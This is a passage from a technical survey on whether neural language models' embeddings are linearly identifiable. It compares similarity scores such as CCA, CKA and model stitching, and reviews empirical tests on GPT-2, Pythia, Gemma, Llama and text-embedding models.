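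To compute most scores, we run both models on the same n inputs and write their vectors as the rows of two n × d matrices, F and F′. We then centre the matrices by subtracting each column's mean. The theorem predicts that F = F′Aᵀ. Below, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

### Scores computed from the vectors

Linear regression looks for the matrix W that best predicts one model's vectors from the other's:

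R² = 1 − min ‖F − F′W‖² / ‖F‖², where the minimum runs over all d × d matrices W.

R² is the share of the variance in F that the best linear map explains, and 1 − R² is the regression error. R² depends on which model is used to predict the other, as in the earlier example of the wide and narrow models.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two models alike. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of F and a weighted sum of the columns of F′ that correlate as strongly as possible over the n inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, and continues until there are d correlations. Their average is the mean CCA:

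mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d) / d.

An invertible linear map doesn't change mean CCA, because it changes which weights produce a given weighted sum of the coordinates but not which sums are available. Mean CCA is 1 when such a map relates the two sets of vectors exactly.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first reduces each set of vectors to its top principal components, usually just enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then computes the mean CCA between the two reduced sets.

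Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version is

linear CKA = ‖FᵀF′‖² / (‖FᵀF‖ ‖F′ᵀF′‖).

The numerator of CKA sums, over all pairs of inputs, the pair's inner product in one model times its inner product in the other. The score is therefore high when the same pairs have large inner products in both models. Kornblith and colleagues also show that CKA and CCA both compare every principal component of one model with every principal component of the other. CCA counts all these comparisons equally, while CKA weights each by the variance that the two components explain.

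Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the order of distances. For each input i, let N(i) be the k inputs whose vectors lie nearest to it in the first model, and N′(i) the k nearest in the second. The score is the average over all inputs of

|N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k,

the fraction of neighbours that the two models share.

The table compares the transformations these scores ignore with those the theorem allows for embeddings. It includes model stitching, which a later subsection explains.

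| | Rotations and reflections | Overall rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Adding a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the model has biases |
| Regression R² | Yes | Yes | Only for the predicting model | Yes |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
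| Neighbour overlap (ordinary distance) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stitching with a linear connector | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the connector has a bias |

Mean CCA comes closest to the theorem, but it doesn't involve the unembeddings, so we can't use it to check that they transform by A⁻ᵀ. If we swapped the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" in a copy of GPT-2, the mean CCA between the copy and the original would still be 1, although their predictions would differ. Equal probabilities imply a mean CCA of 1, but the converse doesn't hold.

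### A stretched copy

Suppose the first model's vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates (a, b), each with variance 1, and the second model's vectors are (a, 10b). The two sets are linearly equivalent, with a diagonal matrix relating them, so their mean CCA is 1. For CKA we can replace the matrix products by covariances, because the factor n − 1 cancels. The covariance matrix of the first set is the identity, that of the second is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, and the matrix of covariances between the sets is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. Therefore

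linear CKA = (1² + 10²) / (√(1 + 1) × √(1 + 100²)) = 101 / 141.4 ≈ 0.71.

Two representations can therefore be linearly equivalent even if their CKA is below 1. The score can be much lower in higher dimensions. If d coordinates have equal variance and a linear copy stretches one of them, CKA approaches 1/√d as the stretch grows, which is about 0.04 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

If we replace the copy's first coordinate with unrelated noise z of variance 1, the copy becomes (z, 10b). It has lost half of the original's information, yet some scores hardly change.

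| Score | Copy (a, 10b) | Copy (z, 10b) |
|---|---|---|
| R², predicting the copy from the original | 1 | 0.99 |
| R², predicting the original from the copy | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.714 | 0.707 |

CKA gives nearly the same score to an exact linear relation and to one that is half noise, because the stretched coordinate dominates the score. That coordinate explains 99.01% of each copy's variance, so SVCCA discards the other one and gives both relations the same score.

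Neighbour overlap can also be below 1 for equivalent models, because an invertible linear map can change which vector is nearest to another, as in the example with four outputs in the previous section.

### Strong relations in noise

Scores that don't change under any invertible linear map can also overstate agreement. In a plane, an invertible linear map and a shift can move any three points that don't lie on a line onto any other three such points. In d dimensions, the same is true of d + 1 points in general position. So if we compare two models with 768 dimensions on 769 inputs, regression fits perfectly and the mean CCA is 1, even if one model's vectors are random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every such score has this problem, because it must give the same value to every full-rank representation whose width is at least the number of inputs.

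The effect fades slowly as the number of inputs n grows. After centring, each column of F has n − 1 free values, and regression fits them with d weights. On average it therefore explains a fraction d/(n − 1) of the variance even when the two models are unrelated. The next table gives approximate scores for two unrelated sets of Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions and equal variance in every direction.

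| Inputs | Regression R² | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 769 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 1,537 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| 7,681 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 76,801 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA grows in proportion to d/n, whereas that of neighbour overlap is exactly k/(n − 1), regardless of width. Real vectors usually vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the chance level of CKA but not that of CCA.

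The simplest remedy is to use many more inputs than dimensions. For regression, one can also fit W on some inputs and compute R² on others, where a map fitted to noise gets a low R². One can also estimate the chance level by shuffling which inputs are paired, as Gröger and colleagues do.

SVCCA instead reduces the number of dimensions. If 50 principal components explain 99% of the variance, replacing 1,537 inputs with those components lowers the chance level of R² from 0.50 to 0.03. But SVCCA assumes that directions with little variance are noise. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested this assumption on image classifiers by passing one network's vectors to another through only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The second network classified more accurately when they trained this connection on the task than when they chose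 the dimensions that preserved the most variance. They concluded that a component's size is a poor guide to how much information it contains.

SVCCA and linear CKA can also fail as tests of the theorem, because the variance in a direction depends on the linear map A between the models. Suppose one model's vectors are (10a, b) and the other's are (a, 10b), where a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The models are linearly equivalent, but SVCCA keeps only a from the first and only b from the second, so it gives a score of 0. Linear CKA gives 0.02.

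### The dispute over the right invariance

Raghu and colleagues argued that a score should ignore all invertible linear maps because the next layer of a network can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues accept that this is intuitive but argue for ignoring only rotations, reflections and overall scale, partly because of the sample-size problem.

The first is that a network's training is sensitive to linear maps of its inputs. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a direction can change what the network learns, especially if training stops early. Rotating the inputs, however, does not change the distribution of outcomes if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction.

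The second is that scale is useful and consistent between networks. Kornblith and colleagues observe that networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components, and so similar distances between examples. Style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, relies on these distances. Mean CCA ignores scale, so it does not distinguish two networks that agree only in their large components from two that agree only in their small ones.

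They also proposed testing a score by whether it matches each layer of one network with its counterpart in another network of the same architecture. For ten-layer image classifiers, linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time and mean CCA 1.4%. Linear CKA's large advantage did not carry over to transformers trained to translate, where mean CCA succeeded 85% to 95% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer they took the vectors. Sample size probably explains part of the difference, since an early layer of one of these image classifiers has thousands of neurons.

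The counterargument from identifiability theory is Nielsen and colleagues' criterion from the first section, that a score should ignore exactly the changes that don't affect the output distribution. At the last layer these changes include stretching, so penalising it lowers the score between models that behave identically on every input. The sample-size argument is weak here, because a language model can produce a new vector for every position in a large corpus. The two arguments about training concern which of the equivalent models gradient descent tends to reach, and the theorem does not address that question.

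The identifiability criterion has a drawback: a score that ignores exactly the allowed transformations can depend only on the two models' distributions. This is because, under the diversity condition, each distribution corresponds to exactly one class of equivalent models. For example, the score that Nielsen and colleagues proposed in 2025 compares Lᵀf(x) with L′ᵀf′(x), and the proof of the theorem shows that these vectors are the models' log ratios. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues use the unembeddings to construct the matrix that should map f′(x) to f(x), and measure what it leaves unexplained. They prove that this dissimilarity is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero. The logit distance is the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits, after centring the logits for each input.

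Regression and CCA cannot detect any resemblance beyond what the probabilities already imply. CKA can, since a value of 1 means that the vectors agree up to rotation, scale and a shift, which is a closer match than the theorem guarantees. Regression or CCA with enough inputs is therefore better for testing whether models are linearly equivalent, and CKA is better for testing whether training makes them more alike than that. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues wrote that they did not claim their measure was the right one and that the choice was an open question.

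### Model stitching

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's vectors. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give a formal definition. Let u(x) be the vector that the first layers of one network, the sender, compute for an input, and let h be the remaining layers of another network, the receiver. A small connector s joins them, so the stitched network computes h(s(u(x))). Both networks stay frozen while the researchers train s. The stitching penalty is

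min Loss(h ∘ s ∘ u) − Loss(receiver), where the minimum runs over a chosen family of connectors s.

A penalty of zero means that the receiver performs as well with the sender's layers as with its own. The family of connectors determines which transformations the test ignores. If the family contains only rotations, the test ignores only rotations.

Stitching is also unaffected by parts of a representation that the receiving model doesn't use. For example, Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a linear connector can discard them. This makes stitching suitable for comparing models with different widths or unused dimensions.

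A linear connector S at the last layer tests the theorem directly. Only the receiver's unembeddings are applied after it, so the stitched logits are (S f′(x))·g(y). If f = A f′, setting S = A reproduces the receiver's logits exactly. Conversely, if the stitched model has the receiver's probabilities for every input and the shifted unembeddings span all d dimensions, then f = S f′. This follows from the proof of the theorem, where L = L′ because the two models share their unembeddings.

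The converse requires diverse unembeddings and equal probabilities, not just equal accuracy. If a receiver sorts pictures into 10 classes, with 512 dimensions and nine linearly independent shifted unembeddings, we can choose S to make the nine log ratios any linear functions of f′(x). Stitching at the last layer is then the same as training a new linear classifier on the sender's embedding, and its success shows nothing about the receiver's embedding. The test is much stricter in GPT-2, where the connector has about 590,000 weights and must work with 38.6 million fixed unembedding numbers.

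At earlier layers, the receiver still applies nonlinear layers, which can turn different vectors into the same output. A linear connector that works there therefore shows only that the receiver can use a linear transformation of the sender's vectors. A flexible connector shows even less, since a deep enough one could solve the task itself and send the receiver any vector that produces the right answer. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues used simple connectors. As a control, they stitched an untrained sender to a trained receiver and found a high penalty, especially at late layers. When they instead retrained all of the receiver's remaining layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

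Even a linear connector can succeed without reproducing the receiver's own vectors. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting with the identity map as the connector, then trained the connector to lower the CKA at the join while keeping the network's predictions. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when the sender's vectors came from a much later layer than the one they replaced in the receiver. They suspect the connector finds different vectors that happen to work. For example, a late layer may have already separated the classes, so the connector only has to send each class to some point that the receiver classifies correctly.

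The connector's training objective also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes task loss matching, which trains the connector to improve the stitched network's output, from direct matching, which uses ordinary regression to fit the sender's vectors to the receiver's. Direct matching can fail where task loss matching succeeds. In experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, connectors fitted by least squares made accuracy collapse at several layers, while connectors trained on the task came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers of one network. When they trained a connector on the task starting from the least-squares solution, R² fell as the predictions improved, because least squares doesn't weight errors by how much they affect the receiver's later layers.

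*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that output matching is too lenient a test of similarity and direct matching too strict. It proposes training the connector so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's activations at every layer from the join to the second-to-last.

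## Tests of the prediction on trained models

The theorem applies to two models with the same width, the same outputs and the same probabilities. Researchers can approximate these conditions by training one architecture twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If both runs approach the same distribution, their embeddings should approach a linear relation. Models trained on different data need not learn the same distribution, so the theorem makes no prediction about them. If their embeddings are linearly related anyway, something else must explain it, such as similar statistics in the two datasets. Most published tests compare models that differ in more than their random starting weights.

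### Training the same model twice

Roeder and colleagues ran the first tests in 2020. In one, they trained only two copies of a small language model on a corpus of about a billion words, with two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. The two plots looked different, but a linear regression from one onto the other aligned a sample of words. A two-dimensional model can't match the distribution of English, so the two copies seem to have reached nearly the same best approximation, which the theorem does not guarantee.

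In Roeder and colleagues' simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the models could match the source of the labels exactly, so approximation was not a problem. They added 20 inputs of pure noise to make the task harder and trained two networks from different random weights. After about 4,000 training steps, the mean CCA between the two embeddings was close to its maximum, and plotting the first coordinate of one against that of the other gave nearly a straight line.

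The third experiment used contrastive predictive coding models trained on CIFAR-10 to match a patch from the top half of a picture with one from the bottom half. Both f and g were three-layer networks with 64-dimensional outputs. Mean CCA between separately trained models increased during training and was higher with more training pictures. It was also higher with wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units, for both f and g. Chance agreement probably contributed little, since two unrelated sets of 64-dimensional vectors have a mean CCA of only about 0.10 on 5,000 pictures.

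The theorem predicts these increases only if more data and wider layers bring the two models' probabilities closer together, and Roeder and colleagues did not measure whether they do. They also scored f and g separately, so they did not test whether the matrix for g is the inverse transpose of the matrix for f.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on the four sizes of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released, with widths of 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and took the vectors at the last layer and at three earlier layers. They compared all six pairs of models using SVCCA, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components. The vectors were much more similar across models at the last layer than at the earlier ones, which they took as support for the theorem.

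The four models share training data and a tokeniser, but the equal-width theorem doesn't cover them. Their output distributions also differ. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured a cross-entropy of 3.07 for the smallest GPT-2 and 2.77 for the next size up on the same text. The two losses would be equal if the models assigned the same probabilities.

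Keeping only the principal components also limits the result. With 16 components, SVCCA compares only the directions in which the vectors vary most, which have no special role in the theorem. With 768, it keeps the whole space of the smallest model but less than half the dimensions of the largest. The experiment does show that, among models trained on the same data, high-variance directions agree more at the layer that feeds the softmax. We would expect this if matching the same token probabilities makes the last layers more similar, but the experiment doesn't measure how closely a single linear map relates them.

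### Stitching image classifiers

In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi found that certain early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier, when joined by a small trained connector. Bansal and colleagues tested this systematically in 2021. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, using several convolutional architectures and a vision transformer. They replaced the first layers of one network with those of the other, at every possible depth, using a connector that applied the same linear map at every position in the image. The stitched networks' test error was at most about 3 percentage points higher than that of the network whose first layers were replaced. Pairs trained on separate sets of images from the same source gave similar results.

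CKA between networks that differed only in their random initialization varied widely with architecture and layer, and was sometimes close to zero. So the networks were interchangeable in function, but their representations were not close to rotations of each other.

Other comparisons changed the training task or the amount of data. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues stitched a ResNet-50 trained on labels to ResNet-50s that had learned their features without labels, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks only to tell animals from objects, or on partly or entirely random labels, and stitched them to a network trained on the correct ten classes. The first half of these networks' layers worked about as well as the receiver's own, unless all the labels were random. Features from a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000.

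These results support a weaker claim than linear identifiability. They concern error rates rather than probabilities, and, as the previous section showed, a connector can succeed without reproducing the receiver's own vectors.

### Linear maps within a family of language models

Chen and colleagues applied stitching to pairs of language models from the same family, which share training data and a tokeniser but differ in width. They fitted linear maps with a constant term between middle layers, in both directions at once, by minimising the squared error. The table gives the cross-entropy on web text for each model alone and for the two combinations.

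| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | First layers of smaller, last of larger | First layers of larger, last of smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. The stitched models do far better than chance, since guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens gives a loss of 10.8, but every one has a higher loss than the smaller model alone. In the worst case, feeding the output of Gemma 2B's first layers into Gemma 9B's last layers raises the larger model's loss by 0.92, which divides the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 2.5.

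Mapping vectors from the smaller model to the larger and back raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of a shared representation, because almost any linear map into a wider space can be undone, and the training objective rewarded maps that undo each other.

Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia 70M and applied to vectors mapped down from Pythia 160M were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself. Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a given European language and transferred them between the two model sizes. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, and for others it had almost no effect. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages.

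The theorem implies that probes and steering vectors transfer between models by different maps. Suppose f = A f′. A steering vector v′ is a displacement of the second model's embedding, so it becomes A v′ in the first model. A probe with weights w′ becomes A⁻ᵀw′, by the rule for linear classifiers in the first section. The two rules give the same direction for every vector only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

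*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map from one model's unembeddings to another's by least squares, then used that map to transfer steering vectors. In most cases the transferred vectors had effects similar to the originals, both between GPT-2 sizes and from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. If the theorem's relation held, such a map would be right for probes but wrong for steering vectors unless A was close to a rotation, so the result suggests that the models resemble each other more closely than linear equivalence requires. However, Meta made the two smaller Llama models by pruning an 8-billion-weight model, so their similarity to it is weak evidence about independently trained models.

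*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead fits the map on hidden states, which is the right kind for steering. But it also adds the map's constant term to the steering vector, even though the constant cancels when one state is subtracted from another.

### Linear maps between families

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, ran the closest test at the last layer for models from different developers. They fitted a linear map with a constant term from one model's final vectors to another's, then used the second model's unembeddings, unchanged, to choose each next token. Where the tokenisers split a text differently, they paired each token with the other model's token that ended at the same character or, if none did, at the next possible one.

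On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and Llama-3-8B scored 58%. Qwen's vectors with Llama's unembeddings scored 68%, and Llama's vectors with Qwen's unembeddings scored 48%. The score seems to depend mainly on the model that computes the vectors. But a multiple-choice test only requires the map between models to rank four letters correctly. Llama's vectors scored 49% even with the unembeddings of Gemma-3-270M, which scored 22% alone, below the 25% expected from guessing.

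Writing whole answers was much harder. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion weights, text quality correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens on which the two tokenisers agreed. The tokenisers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in the good pairs and at most 24% in the pairs that failed. Human raters gave the good pairs 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for good models on their own. The theorem requires the same outputs, so a dependence on the tokeniser is unsurprising. The dependence may also arise because paired vectors come from different points in the text when the tokenisers disagree, which makes the data used to fit the map worse.

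Gorbett and Jana report that the fit reached machine precision, with a residual of about 10⁻¹². They fitted a map with about 4,000 input dimensions to 1.55 million pairs of vectors, so a residual that small would mean that the two models were exactly linearly related. The figure must describe the solver's numerical accuracy, and it doesn't measure the fit on held-out text.

The matrix A in the theorem is the same for every input, so a good test is to fit the map on one kind of text and apply it to another. Gorbett and Jana did this with five text-embedding models, which compute one vector for a whole text. They trained a classifier on one model's vectors, then applied it to another model's vectors through a map fitted on unrelated text from sources such as Wikipedia. For three pairs of models, accuracy at sorting encyclopedia entries by subject was 54% to 80%, compared with 99% for the classifier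 on its own model. For news topics it was 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93%. Accuracy fell much less, often by under one point, when the map was fitted on the task's own training texts. So a linear map captures much of the relation between these models but does not hold equally well for all texts.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which differ in developer, architecture and tokeniser. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia passages using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. R² was between 0.48 and 0.70 on held-out Wikipedia passages, but fell to between 0.13 and 0.47 on the texts they used to study truthfulness and sentiment. Because they had only a few passages per dimension, some of the unexplained variance may come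 from error in estimating the map.

They then transferred probes and steering vectors between models, using one rule for probes and another for steering vectors, for six ordered pairs of models and two concepts. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and kept less than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because the receiving models' own probes were almost perfect, which compresses the differences between scores. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, still more than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases.

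Sadeghi and Becker also report that each kind of direction transferred well only under its own rule. If the models had been rotations of each other, the two rules would have agreed. Noise can also make the rules disagree, because least squares shrinks the directions it predicts badly, and does so differently in the forward and reverse maps. By contrast, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports approximate agreement up to a rotation. It fits the rotation on vectors for one set of words and tests it by steering a second model towards words left out of the fit, with random directions and shuffled pairs as controls.

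The table shows what each design holds fixed.

| Comparison | Training data | Width | Possible outputs | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues, retrained models | Same | Same | Same | Last |
| Roeder and colleagues, GPT-2 | Same | Different | Same | Last, and three earlier |
| Bansal and colleagues, retrained classifiers | Same, or separate samples from one source | Same | Same | All |
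| Chen and colleagues | Same | Different | Same | Middle |
| Gorbett and Jana, text generation | Different | Different for most pairs | Partly shared | Last |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Different | Different for most pairs | Different | Middle |

Only the models in the first row meet every premise except exactly equal probabilities, and they were small. The second row controls for data and tokeniser but not width. In the last two rows, data, architecture and tokeniser all differ, so a poor fit can't be traced to any one of them. A good fit can't be attributed to the theorem either, because models from different developers learn from overlapping web text. The next section covers comparisons among Pythia models and among masked autoencoders, which add to the evidence on models from a single source.

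### Translating text embeddings without pairs

All the maps so far were learned from vectors that two models had computed for the same texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, which doesn't need shared texts. Its training data are a million vectors from one text-embedding model and a million from another, computed from separate sets of passages. It trains a translator to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's real ones. Two further losses train the translator to recover the original vector when translating there and back, and to preserve the inner products between vectors.

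They tested five models of width 768. GTE, E5 and Stella started from BERT, GTR from T5, and Granite from RoBERTa. They found each translated vector's nearest neighbour among 8,192 real vectors from the target model and checked whether both came from the same text. The table compares vec2vec with leaving the vectors unchanged and with optimal transport, which matches the two sets of vectors as wholes and, unlike vec2vec, uses the 8,192 candidates to do so.

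| Method | Different starting networks: cosine similarity | Correct match | Both started from BERT: cosine similarity | Correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.74 to 0.87 | 82% to 100% | 0.78 to 0.92 | 99% to 100% |
| No translation | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0% | 0.38 to 0.68 | 99% to 100% |
| Optimal transport | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0% | 0.69 to 0.87 | 100% |

The three models that started from BERT were already compatible without any translation, evidently because later training did not erase their shared starting point. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that independent models converge, which only the pairs with different starting networks test. Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of translation quality here. From Granite to GTE, optimal transport scored 0.85 with no correct matches, while vec2vec scored 0.87 with 95% correct. The scores are probably this close because most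 GTE vectors point in similar directions.

The vec2vec method relies on inner products being preserved between models, which linear equivalence alone does not guarantee because an arbitrary invertible linear map can change them. When Jha and colleagues removed the loss that preserves inner products, correct matches from GTE to GTR fell from 91% to zero. The vec2vec translator is also a nonlinear network, so its success does not show that the models' representations are linearly related. Dar (2025) provided evidence of a linear relation for the same models in *mini-vec2vec*. He grouped each model's vectors into clusters, paired the clusters whose similarities to one another had the same pattern, and fitted a rotation to the resulting rough matches. He then refined the map repeatedly, letting it depart slightly from a rotation. This linear method matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy with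 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million.

If these models had equal probabilities, identifiability theory would lead us to expect a near-rotation. Text-embedding models typically use one network for both the input and the candidates, and in that case A must be a rotation or reflection, as in deep metric learning. But the models had different training data, so their probabilities need not be equal, and the agreement has limits. Jha and colleagues trained their translators on Wikipedia passages and questions. On tweets, the translators for pairs with different starting networks still found the correct match 53% to 100% of the time, although from only 800 candidates. On medical records, with 8,192 candidates again, they found it 1% to 60% of the time.

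## Layers before the last one

The linear identifiability theorem covers only the last layer because its proof relies on the embedding affecting the probabilities only through inner products with the unembeddings. The vectors at an earlier layer pass through further nonlinear layers, which can compensate for a nonlinear change in those vectors, so equal outputs give no reason to expect exact agreement at earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues found that the four sizes of GPT-2 agreed less at earlier layers than at the last.

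### Undoing a nonlinear change

As in model stitching, let u(x) be the vector at an inner layer and h the layers above it, so that the network computes h(u(x)). Take any invertible function φ, however nonlinear, and define a second network by

u′(x) = φ(u(x)),

h′(z) = h(φ⁻¹(z)).

Then h′(u′(x)) = h(φ⁻¹(φ(u(x)))) = h(u(x)), so the two networks give the same output for every input.

For example, let the inner layer have two coordinates (a, b) and let φ(a, b) = (a, b + a²). Suppose a concept is present exactly when b is positive, so a linear probe can detect it in the first network. The concept is absent at (2, −1) and (−2, −1) and present at (0, 3). The second network represents these inputs as (2, 3), (−2, 3) and (0, 3). The point where the concept is present now lies on the line between the other two, so no linear probe can separate it from them. Under the diversity condition, the linear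 identifiability theorem rules out such a change at the last layer.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) states the general rule that the outputs determine a property of the inner layer exactly when every admissible network with those outputs has the property, or none does. Few interesting properties meet this condition if the layer's width can vary between networks. The extra width can hold information that the later layers ignore, such as the background of a photograph, just as a classifier's unused dimensions can. Equal outputs therefore can't show that a network has discarded the background.

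The construction assumes that the layers can compute φ and φ⁻¹, which a fixed architecture may not allow. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out that the next layer can easily undo a linear change. If that layer multiplies the inner vector by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WQ⁻¹ cancels any invertible matrix Q. But the layers below must also be able to produce Q u(x), and rectified units generally can't, because they act on each coordinate separately. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that a network of rectified units can have weights that its function determines up to the order of the neurons and a positive rescaling of each. This result holds among generic weights, which excludes exceptional cases, and it compares networks with the same architecture and exactly the same function, whereas two training runs agree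 only approximately.

### The theorem for inner layers

The φ in the example bends the space, so h′ has to bend it back. If we know that the upper layers of both networks hardly distort distances, neither can undo much bending. Nelson and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They measure distortion by a constant L such that, for any two sufficiently close inner vectors z₁ and z₂,

‖z₁ − z₂‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

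If L = 0, h preserves distances exactly. If L = 1, it may double or halve them. The theorem has three premises:

- Any two optimal networks give the same outputs.
- In each network, h is smooth, sends different inner vectors to different outputs and satisfies the inequality above.
- The inner vectors fill a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

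Then for any two optimal networks there is a rigid motion U, which is a combination of a rotation or reflection and a shift, such that

‖u′(x) − U(u(x))‖ ≤ c_d √(2L + L²) Δ for almost every input x.

Here Δ is the largest distance between two of the first network's inner vectors, and c_d depends only on the dimension d.

The two inner layers lead to the same output, h(u(x)) = h′(u′(x)), so the map T = h′⁻¹ ∘ h turns u(x) into u′(x). Both h and h′⁻¹ change short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Because the region is convex, we can add up short steps along a straight line, so the same factor bounds long distances too. T therefore changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ. By a theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001), some rigid motion is then within the stated error of T.

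In the example, φ stretches one direction by a factor of about 4.2 where a = 2. Two networks related by φ therefore cannot both have L below 1.06, because (1 + L)² must be at least that factor.

### How much the bound guarantees

The error goes to zero as L does, but the constants are large. Nelson and colleagues give c₃ ≈ 18.8, so in three dimensions the bound is smaller than Δ, the width of the whole cloud of vectors, only if L is below about 0.0014. The upper layers would then have to preserve every short distance to within about 0.14%. The recursive formula for c_d grows roughly exponentially with the dimension d, giving more than 3,900 for ten dimensions and more than 10²⁶⁸ for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. These are worst-case constants, and smaller ones may hold, but the current formula gives no usable bound for a real language model.

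L is also hard to measure. The largest and smallest singular values of h's Jacobian show how much h stretches and shrinks at a single point, but L has to bound this at every point and in every direction. A single direction that barely affects h's output makes L very large, and a classifier should have many such directions, because it discards whatever doesn't affect the class. In a transformer, the output also depends on the inner vectors at all earlier positions, so h acts on the whole sequence of vectors.

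Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation is that this premise is hard to test. They argue that weight decay, normalisation and residual connections push the singular values towards 1. But even if all the singular values were between 0.9 and 1.1, L would be about 0.11 and the bound in three dimensions would be 9Δ.

A further problem arises for language models and classifiers, because Nelson and colleagues treat the last-layer embedding as the network's output. The proof needs two models to have identical outputs, but equal probabilities determine the embedding only up to an invertible matrix A. If h were the identity map, L would be 0 and the inner layer would be the embedding itself. The theorem would then imply that the two models' embeddings differ by exactly a rigid motion, although they can differ by any invertible A. Taking the centred logits as the output repairs the argument,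 because models with equal probabilities have the same centred logits. The distortion must then include the unembedding matrix, whose dozen near-zero singular values in GPT-2 Small would make L very large.

### Autoencoders on handwritten digits

Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem in a setting where they could control L. They trained pairs of autoencoders, which compress each input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it. Each pair had two-number codes and was trained from different random starts on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. All the weight matrices were orthogonal, so only the activation function could distort distances. It left positive inputs unchanged and multiplied negative ones by α. With three decoder layers, 1 + L is at most 1/α³, which is 1 for α = 1, about 1.4 for α = 0.9 and 64 for α = 0.25. For α = 0 there is no limit.

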